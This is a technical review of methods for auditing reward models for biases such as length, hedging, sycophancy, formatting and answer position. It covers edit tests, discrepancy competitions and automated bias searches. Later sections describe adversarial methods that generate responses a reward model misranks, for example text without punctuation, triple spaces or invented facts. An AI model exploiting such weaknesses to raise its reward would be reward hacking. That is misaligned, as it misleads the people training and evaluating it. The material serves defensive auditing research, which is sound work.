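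Labelled pairs can also be used to compare ranking accuracy when the chosen response is longer with accuracy when it is shorter. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, made this comparison on the first RewardBench. FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly when the chosen response was longer, but only 77.9% when it was shorter. GRM, a 2-billion-parameter model, scored 89.9% and 89.3%. The two models' overall accuracy differed by only about two points, which would have revealed little of this difference in length bias. FsfairX's lower accuracy on pairs with a shorter chosen response is probably not due to those pairs being harder, since GRM should then have done worse on them too.

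Neither check proves that length causes the higher score. Longer responses to the same prompt may be better because they cover more of the question, or worse, for instance when a weak language model goes wrong in a calculation and keeps writing. To isolate the effect of length, the developer has to change the length while keeping everything else the same.

### Changing the length and keeping the answer correct

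Fein and colleagues did this with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Math suits this because a program can check the final answer, and correct solutions can be short or long. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, then took one incorrect solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times as long while keeping the answer. These verbose correct solutions averaged 477 words.

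Each reward model scored all three solutions. The test measures how often the concise correct solution and the verbose correct solution each score higher than the incorrect one. The incorrect solution is the same in both comparisons, so a reward model without a length bias should be right equally often.

The table shows the results for five reward models, along with the correlations that Fein and colleagues measured for the same models. The within-prompt correlations come from 64 responses to each prompt, on open-ended requests and on GSM8K problems. DeBERTa is an older reward model from 2023. Malik and colleagues trained the Ai2 model for RewardBench 2.

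| Reward model | Pooled correlation, RewardBench 2 | Within prompt, open-ended | Within prompt, math | Concise correct beats incorrect | Verbose correct beats incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.611 | +0.168 | +0.297 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | +0.465 | +0.088 | −0.024 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | +0.296 | +0.065 | −0.005 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | +0.369 | −0.061 | +0.030 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
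| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | +0.267 | +0.134 | +0.022 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa has the usual bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, but it picks the correct one 83.7% of the time when that one is much longer. A test set in which correct answers tend to be longer would make it look competent at math.

The four newer models have the opposite bias. The Ai2 model's accuracy drops by 25 points when the correct solution is verbose, so on at least a quarter of the problems it ranks the concise correct solution above the incorrect one but the verbose version below it. The drop is 7.5 points for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, which has the highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper, and 12 to 14 points for the two Qwen models.

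All five pooled correlations are positive. A developer who looked only at these would conclude that every model rewards length and might add a length penalty, which would make the fault in the newer models worse. The within-prompt correlations on math are close to zero for the newer models, so they don't reveal the fault either. One likely reason is that ordinary attempts at a problem differ less in length than a solution and its rewrite do.

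According to Fein and colleagues, developers curated the newer models' training data to remove a preference for long responses, and overcorrected. This explanation is plausible, but the test can't confirm it because it compares finished models. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, since a small language model has more chances to get an intermediate step wrong when it nearly triples a solution's length. One way to check is to add a verbose version of the incorrect solution. If accuracy recovers when both solutions are verbose, length probably caused the drop. If it stays low, the rewrites may be faulty, or the reward model may handle long solutions poorly.

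The result also applies only to math. On open-ended requests, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B has a within-prompt correlation of +0.134 between length and reward, so it may well favor longer answers there and shorter ones in math.

Kim and colleagues built a similar test for responses that no program can check. They took pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite one response to match the other's length, by adding or removing filler and redundant sentences. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed a reward model's ranking. For a reward model with 3 billion parameters, 47% of almost 50,000 pairs were length-biased. The rate can't be applied to ordinary data, because the test used only pairs in which length could have been the reason for the preference. The test also depends on the rewrites keeping the meaning, since a reward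 model should change its ranking if shortening a response removes a useful detail. An automatic check rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites, which could mean that the editing was good or that the check was lenient.

### When a longer response deserves a higher score

Kim and colleagues accept a preference for the longer response if its content is better, and call it length bias if the content is the same or worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) more generally define a feature as spurious if a response's expected true quality doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the response's other features are fixed. For instructions on setting up a router, length predicts quality because longer answers tend to include more of the necessary steps. Among answers with the same number of correct steps, length may no longer predict quality. Whether length counts as spurious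 therefore depends partly on which other features the developer measures.

The right length also depends on the prompt. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) say that people tend to like detail when they request a simple explanation of a topic, but want a direct answer when they ask what makes garlic spicy. They found that the correlation between human ratings and length in a dataset of forum questions differed between academic, cooking and legal topics.

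On prompts where the better responses are longer, an accurate reward model's scores must correlate positively with length, so zero correlation is the wrong target. Fein and colleagues instead aim for scores that don't change with length when correctness is fixed. A developer could also reasonably let a concise correct answer score somewhat higher than a wordy correct one, as long as an incorrect answer never outscores a correct one because it is shorter.

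For open-ended prompts, human ratings of each type of prompt can serve as a rough guide, but they are better treated as a ceiling than as a target because annotators may have their own length bias. Bu and colleagues also measured how much a reward model's accuracy changes when the chosen response is lengthened and the rejected one shortened, compared with the reverse. They reported only the size of this difference. Keeping the sign is more informative because it distinguishes models that reward length from those that penalize it.

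Bu and colleagues also showed that suppressing length too strongly can make a reward model less accurate. They trained reward models on WebGPT, once with the original data and once with data balanced by length using Singhal and colleagues' method. Balancing changed the correlation between score and length from 0.51 to −0.11. The failure rate fell from 64% to 37% on pairs where the chosen response was shorter, but rose from 19% to 44% on pairs where it was longer. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%.

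Bu and colleagues interpret the pairs with a longer chosen response as questions that call for length, but they sorted the pairs by label without examining what each question needed. With this sorting, almost any reduction in the preference for long responses will move failures from one group to the other. The fall in overall accuracy is better evidence of harm, although balancing also discards training pairs, and the smaller dataset may explain part of the fall. Another of their models, which learned how much length should matter for each prompt, had a correlation of −0.02 and an accuracy of 63.2%, so removing the correlation did not in itself require giving up accuracy.

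The overcorrection carried over to the policy trained against the balanced reward model. Its responses averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before reinforcement learning and 261 for the policy trained against the ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as judge, it won 25% of comparisons with that policy and lost 45%. On questions where annotators had chosen the longer response, it won 20% and lost 56%. Even where they had chosen the shorter one, it won only 30% and lost 34%.

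## Testing for other known biases with controlled edits

Lengthening correct GSM8K solutions is one case of a general method. A developer changes only one property of a response, scores both versions, and checks whether the score shifts in a consistent direction over many examples. The method works for any property the developer can change separately, such as confident wording or Markdown, and a similar test works for properties of the prompt.

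### Setting up an edit test

The developer has to decide in advance how the edit should affect the score. Adding a comment to a program doesn't change what the program does, so if the test is about correctness, the score should stay about the same. Other edits should move the score in a known direction. For example, changing one operator so that a program fails its tests should lower the score.

An audit needs edits that should change the score as well as edits that should not, because a model that gave every response the same score would pass every test of the second kind. Fein and colleagues found that DeBERTa, the oldest of the five reward models in the GSM8K test, scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. If DeBERTa passed a test in which the score should not change, that would be little evidence that it judges well.

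Edits that should change the score also provide a unit for measuring bias. Reward scores have no fixed scale, so a shift of 0.15 can't be interpreted by itself. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) added comments to buggy programs, which raised a small reward model's score by 0.154 on average. That increase was almost as large as the 0.158 gap between a correct program and a buggy one, both without comments.

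Edits to the prompt need more care because scores aren't comparable across prompts. The developer should compare the difference in score between two responses, or their order, under each version of the prompt.

### Hedging, agreement and position in five reward models

Fein and colleagues ran edit tests on the five reward models from the GSM8K test, using four collections of questions with known answers. The table shows three of the results. The position column covers only math problems, and the other columns combine all four collections.

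| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Agrees with a user who is wrong | Agrees with a user who is right | Accuracy gap between first and last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% | 37.2 points |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% | 4.4 points |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% | 7.5 points |
| Ai2 Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% | 18.2 points |
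| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% | 24.3 points |
| *Ideal* | 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |

For the hedging test, they wrote each answer in two ways: "The answer is X" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." They required the scores to follow this order:

$$r(\text{correct})\ge r(\text{correct, hedged})\ge r(\text{incorrect, hedged})\ge r(\text{incorrect})$$

A needless hedge makes a correct answer slightly less useful, and a hedge on an incorrect answer at least warns the reader. But a correct answer should never score below an incorrect one, regardless of how either is hedged.

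All five models often broke this rule. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On math, Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct incorrect one in 26.5% of cases. When both answers were incorrect, it scored the hedged one higher in 0.7% of cases. The Ai2 model scored the hedged incorrect answer higher in 62.6% of cases on one collection of general questions, so the bias depends on the type of question as well as the model.

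The penalty was also almost unrelated to correctness. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version on nearly every math problem, whether or not it had ranked that problem's answers correctly without hedges. Training on such scores would reward a policy for not expressing doubt, even where it tends to be wrong.

The test used one fixed hedging phrase, which also makes the answer longer. Adding a confident opening of similar length, such as "Having looked at the question, I can tell you that the answer is X", would show how much of the drop comes from hedging. Fein and colleagues also tested adding a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, and checked whether the label a model scored highest matched the model's accuracy. The best correlation was 0.35. They avoided a numerical scale because some reward models gave higher scores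 to particular numbers, which could have skewed the result.

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. To test for agreement, Fein and colleagues added "I think the answer is X" to the user's message, where X was either correct or incorrect. They kept only questions whose answers the reward model had ranked correctly without the suggestion, because a model that is wrong on its own might reasonably follow the user.

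The two agreement columns need to be read together. The Ai2 model agreed with correct users 99.6% of the time, but it also agreed with incorrect users 58.3% of the time, which suggests that it gives a lot of weight to the user's opinion. DeBERTa stayed with the correct answer in only 60.2% of cases even when the user had just endorsed it, so the extra sentence seems to have disrupted its rankings in general. Some of its 63.3% agreement with incorrect users may come from this instability. Adding a neutral sentence to the prompt would help to separate the instability from the influence of the user's opinion.

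For a scalar reward model, position bias means sensitivity to the order of the answer options in the prompt, because the model scores each response separately. Fein and colleagues listed four possible answers in a sentence and moved the correct one from first to last. DeBERTa was more accurate when the correct answer came last, while the other four models were generally more accurate when it came first. The gap for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B was 24.3 points on math and zero on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks, so testing a single subject can miss the bias. Generative reward models that read two responses together also need a test in which the responses swap places.

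### The style of particular language models

A reward model may also favor text that resembles the output of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this by correlation, because it is hard to change a response's style without changing anything else. For each response, they computed $s_m(y\mid x)$, the log-probability that language model $m$ gives to the response, divided by the response's length in bytes. They then subtracted the median of the same quantity for nine other language models:

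$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\ne m}\,s_p(y\mid x)$$

A high value means the response is more typical of model $m$ than of the others. Subtracting the median removes much of the effect of text that is easy for every model to predict.

They correlated this measure with the scores of 4,800 responses to real user prompts. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, on responses from some individual language models. In those cases, the measure accounted for 4% to 16% of the variation in score ranks (the square of the correlation).

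This is weaker evidence than an edit test. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, which can mislead just as pooled length correlations can. Some language models also write better answers than others, and a reward model should score better answers higher. But the result fits Malik and colleagues' earlier finding that reward models rank answers from their own model family somewhat higher. A developer could test further by having several language models paraphrase the same response and checking that the meaning stays the same.

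### Formatting

Formatting is easier to edit because a script can remove headings, bold text and bullet points, or turn periods into exclamation marks, without changing a word. An unbiased reward model may still score the two versions differently, since a list can make instructions easier to follow. A well-formatted wrong answer scoring higher than a plain correct one is a clearer sign of bias.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the better response has the plainer style. Their overall accuracy averaged 52.5%. They ranked 84.7% of the safety pairs correctly, but 40.9% of the math pairs, 32.4% of the code pairs and 26.1% of the chat pairs. On chat, they usually scored the more elaborate response above the better one.

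They also built a test set called Arena-StyleConflict from human votes, without rewriting any responses. In each pair, people clearly preferred one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The set contains 1,000 pairs in English, with no code. The five reward models agreed with the human choice in 20.3% to 50.7% of pairs, with an average of 32.8%.

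Real responses avoid the artifacts of rewriting, but the pairs are selected so that the preferred response is always the shorter one, and a rule that always picks the shorter response would score 100%. A fair audit also needs a matching set in which people preferred the longer and more formatted response, and a good reward model should do well on both sets. If people usually prefer the longer response, careless votes will also be more common among the pairs where the shorter one won. These pairs also can't separate the effect of formatting from that of length, because the longer response never has less Markdown.

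### Reward Auditor

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) turned edit testing into a formal hypothesis test. It tests whether a particular kind of edit systematically weakens the model's preference for the better response, even if the ranking, and therefore the ranking accuracy, doesn't change.

For each pair, the method uses the predicted preference from the Bradley-Terry model, before the edit ($M_i$) and after it ($M_i'$). With $N$ pairs, it computes the average difference, an effect size $\hat e$ and a test statistic $\hat t$:

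$$M_i=\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad \Delta_i=M_i-M_i',\qquad \hat e=\frac{\bar\Delta}{s_\Delta},\qquad \hat t=\hat e\sqrt N$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average of the differences and $s_\Delta$ is their standard deviation. Suppose an edit lowers the predicted preference by 0.02 on average over 400 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The effect size is 0.2 and the test statistic is 4.

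If the edit had no systematic effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The method therefore runs $B$ rounds, and in each one it randomly flips the signs of the differences and recomputes the statistic. If the result is at least as large as the real statistic in $c$ rounds, the p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$. For example, four such rounds out of 999 give a p-value of 0.005. A reward model fails the test if the p-value is below a chosen level and the effect size is above a chosen tolerance.

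Testing many edits raises the risk of false alarms. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, a model with no weakness would fail at least one about 40% of the time. Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to a chosen level $\alpha$. For $L$ tests, the standard procedure finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ p-values are no higher than $\alpha k/L$, and flags those results. Their version divides this threshold by an estimate of the probability that the edit has no effect. If that estimate is 0.5, the threshold doubles, so weaknesses are easier to detect for kinds of edit that often cause them.

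One study tested 26 reward models with ten edits. Five changed the prompt, for example by adding typos, a random username or a web link. The other five changed the responses, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding Markdown or translating the text. On chat data, the detailed results show at least one significant weakness in 22 of the 26 models, although the paper's text gives 80.7%, which would be 21. Translation weakened 22 models and synonyms weakened 20. A random web link after the prompt weakened 13, although it is irrelevant to which response is better. The models were much more stable on math and code than on chat and safety.

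The results for synonyms and translation are hard to interpret. In one passage, Zang and colleagues say the response edits keep the meaning, but in another they say these two edits alter the "semantic core". If a synonym makes the better response less accurate, a reward model should become less confident in it. The web link is a cleaner test because it leaves both responses unchanged.

The method can also miss a bias because it tests only for a weaker preference. Adding Markdown structure strengthened Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's preference for the better response, with an effect size of −0.489. This shift is larger than the 0.449 for synonyms, but only the synonym result counts as a weakness. A two-sided test would flag both for a closer look.

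The effect size measures how consistent a shift is, but does not measure how many rankings it reverses. The logistic function can also hide large changes in score. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between chosen and rejected responses of 10.68 for Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B and 2.81 for the Ai2 model. Lowering both gaps by two points would move the predicted preference from 0.94 to 0.69 for the Ai2 model but leave it above 0.999 for the Skywork model. Developers should therefore also report the change in the score gap and the number of reversed rankings.

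Zang and colleagues also checked whether the test predicts problems in training. They used PPO to train policies against five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, once on clean data and once with edited prompts and responses. The policy from the edited setting beat its clean counterpart less often as the risk rose, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is promising, but there were only ten reward models, and choosing them from the two ends of the risk scale tends to inflate a correlation. Both the audit and the training also used chat data from RM-Bench.

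### How an edit test can mislead

An edit can change more than intended. Suppose a developer plants bugs by converting programs to syntax trees, changing one element and printing the trees as code again. The printed code has uniform spacing and no comments, while the correct originals keep the formatting people gave them. Formatting alone then reveals which programs have bugs, and a reward model that scores hand-written code higher would seem good at finding errors.

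Weon and Kang guarded against this kind of leak in their code audit. For each of 353 short Python problems, they prepared a correct and a buggy program, and a version of each with added comments. They normalized the code style of all four programs and used the problem's own tests to confirm which ones worked. They then trained a predictor to identify the correct programs from nine formatting measures, such as line length and the number of comments. It did no better than chance, so formatting did not reveal which programs were correct. The same check can be used in most edit tests.

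In one problem, the task was to cube the numbers in a list. A commented program that incorrectly raised them to the fourth power scored −0.955, higher than a correct program without comments, which scored −0.984. Across all the problems, the reward model ranked the uncommented correct program above the commented buggy one 50.7% of the time. When only the correct program had comments, the model ranked it higher 61.5% of the time.

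The effect of adding comments depended on their type. Adding docstring-style comments (text at the start of a function that describes what it does) raised the score by 0.08 on correct code and 0.15 on buggy code, while adding a single bare comment line lowered it by 0.23 and 0.20, respectively. A developer who tried only one of these edits would draw the wrong conclusion about comments in general.

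Correcting for length didn't help, because bare comments and docstrings both make the code longer but move the score in opposite directions. A simple length correction reduced the penalty for bare comments but increased the docstring effect on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. None of the more flexible length corrections that Weon and Kang tried removed all four effects either. Testing each property therefore requires several different edits.

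The main audit covered one small, older reward model, and a larger model from the same family had the opposite bias. Three newer language models, including Anthropic's Opus 5, judged the same programs, and their judgments showed no measurable linear dependence on formatting. The results are more useful as a warning about test design than as evidence about current models.

Language models used for rewriting can also introduce unintended changes, such as smoother phrasing. To study emojis and exclamation marks, Liu and colleagues compared each rewrite with a matched control rewrite, so that changes common to all rewriting would largely cancel out.

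### A starting set of edit tests

These tests cover the biases above. For edits that a language model makes, someone should check a sample by hand.

| Bias | Edit | Expected result | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Add an expression of doubt to correct and incorrect answers | Correct answers stay above incorrect ones | A confident incorrect answer outscores a hedged correct one |
| Agreement with the user | Add the user's own answer to the prompt, correct in one version and incorrect in another | The correct answer stays on top | The user's incorrect answer moves to the top |
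| Position of options | Move the correct option through the list | Equal accuracy at every position | Accuracy is consistently higher at one position |
| Order of responses, for models that compare two | Swap the responses | The same response wins | The winner changes with the order |
| Style of a language model | Have several models paraphrase one response | Similar scores | One model's paraphrases score higher across many prompts |
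| Markdown | Remove the formatting with a script | Little change, unless the formatting helps the reader | A formatted incorrect answer outscores a plain correct one |
| Exclamation marks and emojis | Add or remove them with a script | Little change | The shift is large compared with the gap between good and bad answers |
| Code comments | Add bare comments and docstrings to working and buggy programs | Working programs stay above buggy ones | Comments add as much to the score as fixing the bug |
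| Irrelevant text in the prompt | Add typos, a username or a web link | The same ranking and a similar score gap | The gap changes consistently in one direction |

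## Searching for failures nobody has listed

Edit tests find only the biases that somebody thought of testing. Fein and colleagues were measuring known problems, such as length and overconfidence, when they found two new ones: the style of particular language models and the order of answer options. Liu and colleagues' correction method has a similar limit, because it chooses which attributes to correct for each new dataset from a predefined set. A bias can also depend on the topic. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found that Skywork-V2-Llama-8B gave higher scores to responses with lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not on a broad mixture of prompts, so a test on the broad mixture would have missed this bias.

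Developers can search for unlisted failures in at least three ways. They can look for responses on which two reward models disagree, have a language model propose biases and test for them, or generate responses designed to get the wrong score. Each search needs a judge to decide which response is better, and the judge is usually another language model.

### Disagreement between reward models

If two reward models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders, at least one is wrong, unless the responses are equally good. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, use this to decide which pairs are worth judging. They gathered prompts from six public benchmarks and rewrote them into more varied and complex versions, so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them. They drew 1,000 prompts and collected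 five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.

Ten reward models scored all 5,000 responses. Luo and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to a common range from 0 to 1. With $r'$ for a rescaled score, the discrepancy between reward models A and B on two responses to one prompt is

$$D=\Big|\big[r'_A(x,y_1)-r'_A(x,y_2)\big]-\big[r'_B(x,y_1)-r'_B(x,y_2)\big]\Big|$$

If reward model A scores the first response in a pair 0.6 higher and reward model B scores the second 0.3 higher, the discrepancy is 0.9. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, a judge (Claude Sonnet 4) compared the two responses in each of the ten pairs with the largest discrepancy. This took 450 judgments, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair of responses. A reward model wins a comparison if it agrees with the judge and the other does not, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

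| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Gemma-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-Llama-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama-8B | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Llama-8B (first version) | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-V2-Qwen-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | DeBERTa | 36.7% |
| 9 | Skywork-V2-Llama-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 24.9% |

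The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-V2-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench 2 when Wang and colleagues wrote their paper, but came last here. DeBERTa, which does little better than guessing on RewardBench 2, finished two places above Skywork.

The search selects pairs on which two models disagree, so nearly every comparison has one winner and one loser, and the ten agreement figures average 49.9%. Each figure measures how a model does against these particular rivals on unusually contested pairs, so Skywork-V2-Llama-8B's agreement of 24.9% does not mean that it misranks three quarters of ordinary pairs.

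The rescaling may also affect the ranking. A single extreme score stretches a model's range, so rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores. When that model is compared with one that has no extreme scores, the largest discrepancies will mostly be pairs where the second model is most confident, which may favor the second model. A developer could avoid this by using ranks instead of rescaled scores and selecting only pairs that the two models order differently.

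Not every lost comparison is a clear failure. In one example, a user asks what happens if one lemming jumps off a cliff. Both replies explain that lemming mass suicide is a myth and trace it to a 1958 Disney film. Many readers would accept either reply, but the judge preferred the one that Luo and colleagues describe as comprehensive, and a Skywork model preferred the other.

The ranking changed little across five runs with different prompts and response writers, with most models moving by at most one place. Judging five response pairs for each pairing of models gave nearly the same order as judging 100. The order varied much more when Luo and colleagues picked the pairs at random. But the stability of the ranking doesn't rule out a distortion from the rescaling, which could also repeat from run to run.

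They also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 judged pairs selected by discrepancy, and report that its RewardBench 2 score rose from 56.8 to 59.9. However, the six domain scores they list for the fine-tuned model average 58.0, which would make the gain only 1.2 points. The score on Focus fell by 5.4 points.

The number of pairings grows with the square of the number of reward models, but a developer auditing one model can compare it with three others using 30 judgments. The method can't find a failure that the model shares with all the others, because the models won't disagree.

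### Having a language model propose biases

Wang and colleagues built a search that returns descriptions of biases rather than single examples. It needs only the reward model's scores, with no access to its internal state, and runs separately for each topic:

1. A language model generates user prompts on a topic, such as questions about made-up events. Six other language models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
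2. A language model compares several scored answers to one prompt and proposes attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, because it might then repeat those it knows from its training data.
3. Another language model rewrites answers to add a proposed attribute, changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
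4. The search keeps the attributes that do best at raising the score while making the judge prefer the original. A language model writes four variations of each, and the new candidates go back to step 3.
5. After five rounds, the remaining candidates are tested on held-out prompts, with rewrites by three models from different companies.

An attribute counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but the judge prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. Each full search tests about 320 attributes, so some will pass by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction at the held-out stage, which multiplies each p-value by the number of attributes tested. They then manually removed duplicates and attributes that people would not mind. This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics.

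A final test used another set of unseen prompts and required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. A candidate passed if the second-smallest of its three p-values, doubled and then multiplied by 17 (the number of candidates), was below 0.01. For example, p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.3 give 0.0068, which passes even though one rewriter showed no significant effect. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge.

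The strangest finding was that Skywork-V2-Llama-8B often gives higher scores to text with three spaces between words. The search started from a typo in one sampled answer. Its first candidate, minor spelling errors, lowered the score by 0.40, and a variation with repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spaces, raised the score by 0.91. Three spaces between words raised it by 0.41, and the judge preferred the spaced version in only 3% of cases. None of the sampled answers had triple spaces, so the search could find this bias only through variations. The effect appeared on most but not all conversational topics.

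More worryingly, the reward model favoured invented facts. On questions about made-up events, one candidate attribute was a short, unsourced quotation credited to an official. Wang and colleagues then wrote a broader attribute by hand, which covered any specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the altered version in 15.6% of cases. The search had found a special case of a wider bias, so someone should read the examples behind each result before naming it.

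Some of the 17 candidates are debatable. One was suggesting a mental health professional "if the topic is causing distress" when a user asks for confirmation of a conspiracy theory. In one example, the rewrite added this suggestion to a bare refusal, and a reader could reasonably prefer the rewrite.

Wang and colleagues planted three known biases in a reward model to test what the proposal step misses. The step often found the planted attribute, even when random noise was much stronger than the bias. It did worse when the attribute was very rare or very common in the sampled answers, because high-scoring and low-scoring answers then differed little in that attribute. The variations partly make up for this. With the same total of 320 attributes, the search found stronger and more varied biases in five rounds than in one, though each set-up was run only once.

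Calls to the judge were the main cost, and they limited the main experiments to one family of reward models. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a much smaller search of 50 response pairs scored by a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The search found six potential biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning on data built around these biases improved the results of three reward models on two bias benchmarks. A search this small is a cheap first step, but it will easily miss rare biases.

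### Generating responses that the reward model misranks

Adversarial methods produce examples of failures rather than descriptions of them. They use the reward model's scores to steer a language model towards text that the reward model misjudges. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, argue that using these scores matters because failures vary between reward models, so generic edits miss many of them.

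REFORM starts with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step, it chooses from the model's likely next words, favoring those that lower the reward model's score. The resulting response should still be good but score low. REFORM does the opposite with a second language model, trained on reversed labels, to produce poor responses that score high. It keeps the good responses that score below the rejected response in the original pair, and the poor ones that score above the preferred response. It then adds these to the training data with the correct labels and retrains the reward model.

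Pathmanathan and Huang did this for only the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training the most. Each pair can yield one new good response and one new poor one, so the dataset grew by about 10%. A competing method they tested enlarged it eightfold.

They tested the retrained models on 512 held-out pairs from each of two safety datasets, using four kinds of edit that the search had not targeted: padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings. On average, the retrained models lost less accuracy under these edits than ordinary reward models did, although they did slightly worse with capital letters. In the version published at ACL, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) report an average robustness improvement of 35% to 45%.

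On unedited pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 pairs, the margin of error is about four points, so the test is too small to show whether there was a small loss or none. The search requires no calls to a larger model, but it requires the two language models that write the responses. It also produces examples of failures without explanations, so someone has to work out what the examples have in common.

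Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack reward models. The attacker earns a high reward for responses that the target reward model scores well and a second reward model scores very badly. They tested this method on three leading reward models. Four annotators, who did not know which method had produced each response, checked 50 examples per method. The annotators confirmed failures in 100% of the examples for Skywork-Gemma-27B, 83% for Llama-Nemotron-70B and 79% for Nemotron-340B. Ordinary policies trained for too long against the same reward models produced failures in 18% to 24% of examples.

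Each reward model had its own weakness, such as giving high scores to text without punctuation or with nonsense in the middle. Skywork-Gemma-27B, one of these models, also won the discrepancy competition, so a good result in that competition is weak evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

To retrain the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary one and marked the ordinary one as chosen, so they needed no new human labels. They added about 1,000 of these pairs, and adding more made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks were not very varied. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attacker no longer succeeded.

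The main benefit was stability. On 128 held-out prompts, policies trained against the new reward model stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many training steps. In a synthetic experiment, where a stronger reward model stood in for human values, the best policy was only slightly better than with ordinary training. The score on the first RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. The whole process took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

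Bukharin and colleagues measured robustness to attack by running the same kind of attack again, so the result may not carry over to other failures. Pathmanathan and Huang tested with edits that differed from their search method, so theirs is a better test of whether the repair generalizes.

In the synthetic experiment, the size of the disagreement between two reward models was almost unrelated to true quality on ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.05. On the attacker's responses, the correlation was −0.70. Strong disagreement can therefore help an auditor find severe failures, but mild disagreement is a poor guide to which of two normal answers is worse.

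### When the judge makes the same mistake

The search discards a real failure if the judge makes the same mistake as the reward model. A judge with a bias of its own can also cause the search to record a failure where the reward model was right.

In the attack experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, language models confirmed sometimes fewer and sometimes more failures than people did. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron-70B, while DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 71% and Llama 405B only 24%. For a simpler attack that replaces words with synonyms, tested on Skywork-Gemma-27B, people confirmed 20%, DeepSeek-R1 56% and Llama 405B 2%. Part of the difference arose because a failure counted only if the language model preferred the same response in both orders. Even so, an auditor relying on Llama 405B alone would have rated Llama-Nemotron-70B as fairly robust.

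Adding a second judge helps less than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges err on the same preference pairs. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they estimate the number of independent judges that would give as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, averaged 92% accuracy on 400 RewardBench pairs. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4 independent judges. Two judges that each err on 8% of pairs would both err on 0.64% of pairs if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, they both err on about 4.8%, so the second judge repeats roughly 60% of the first one's mistakes.

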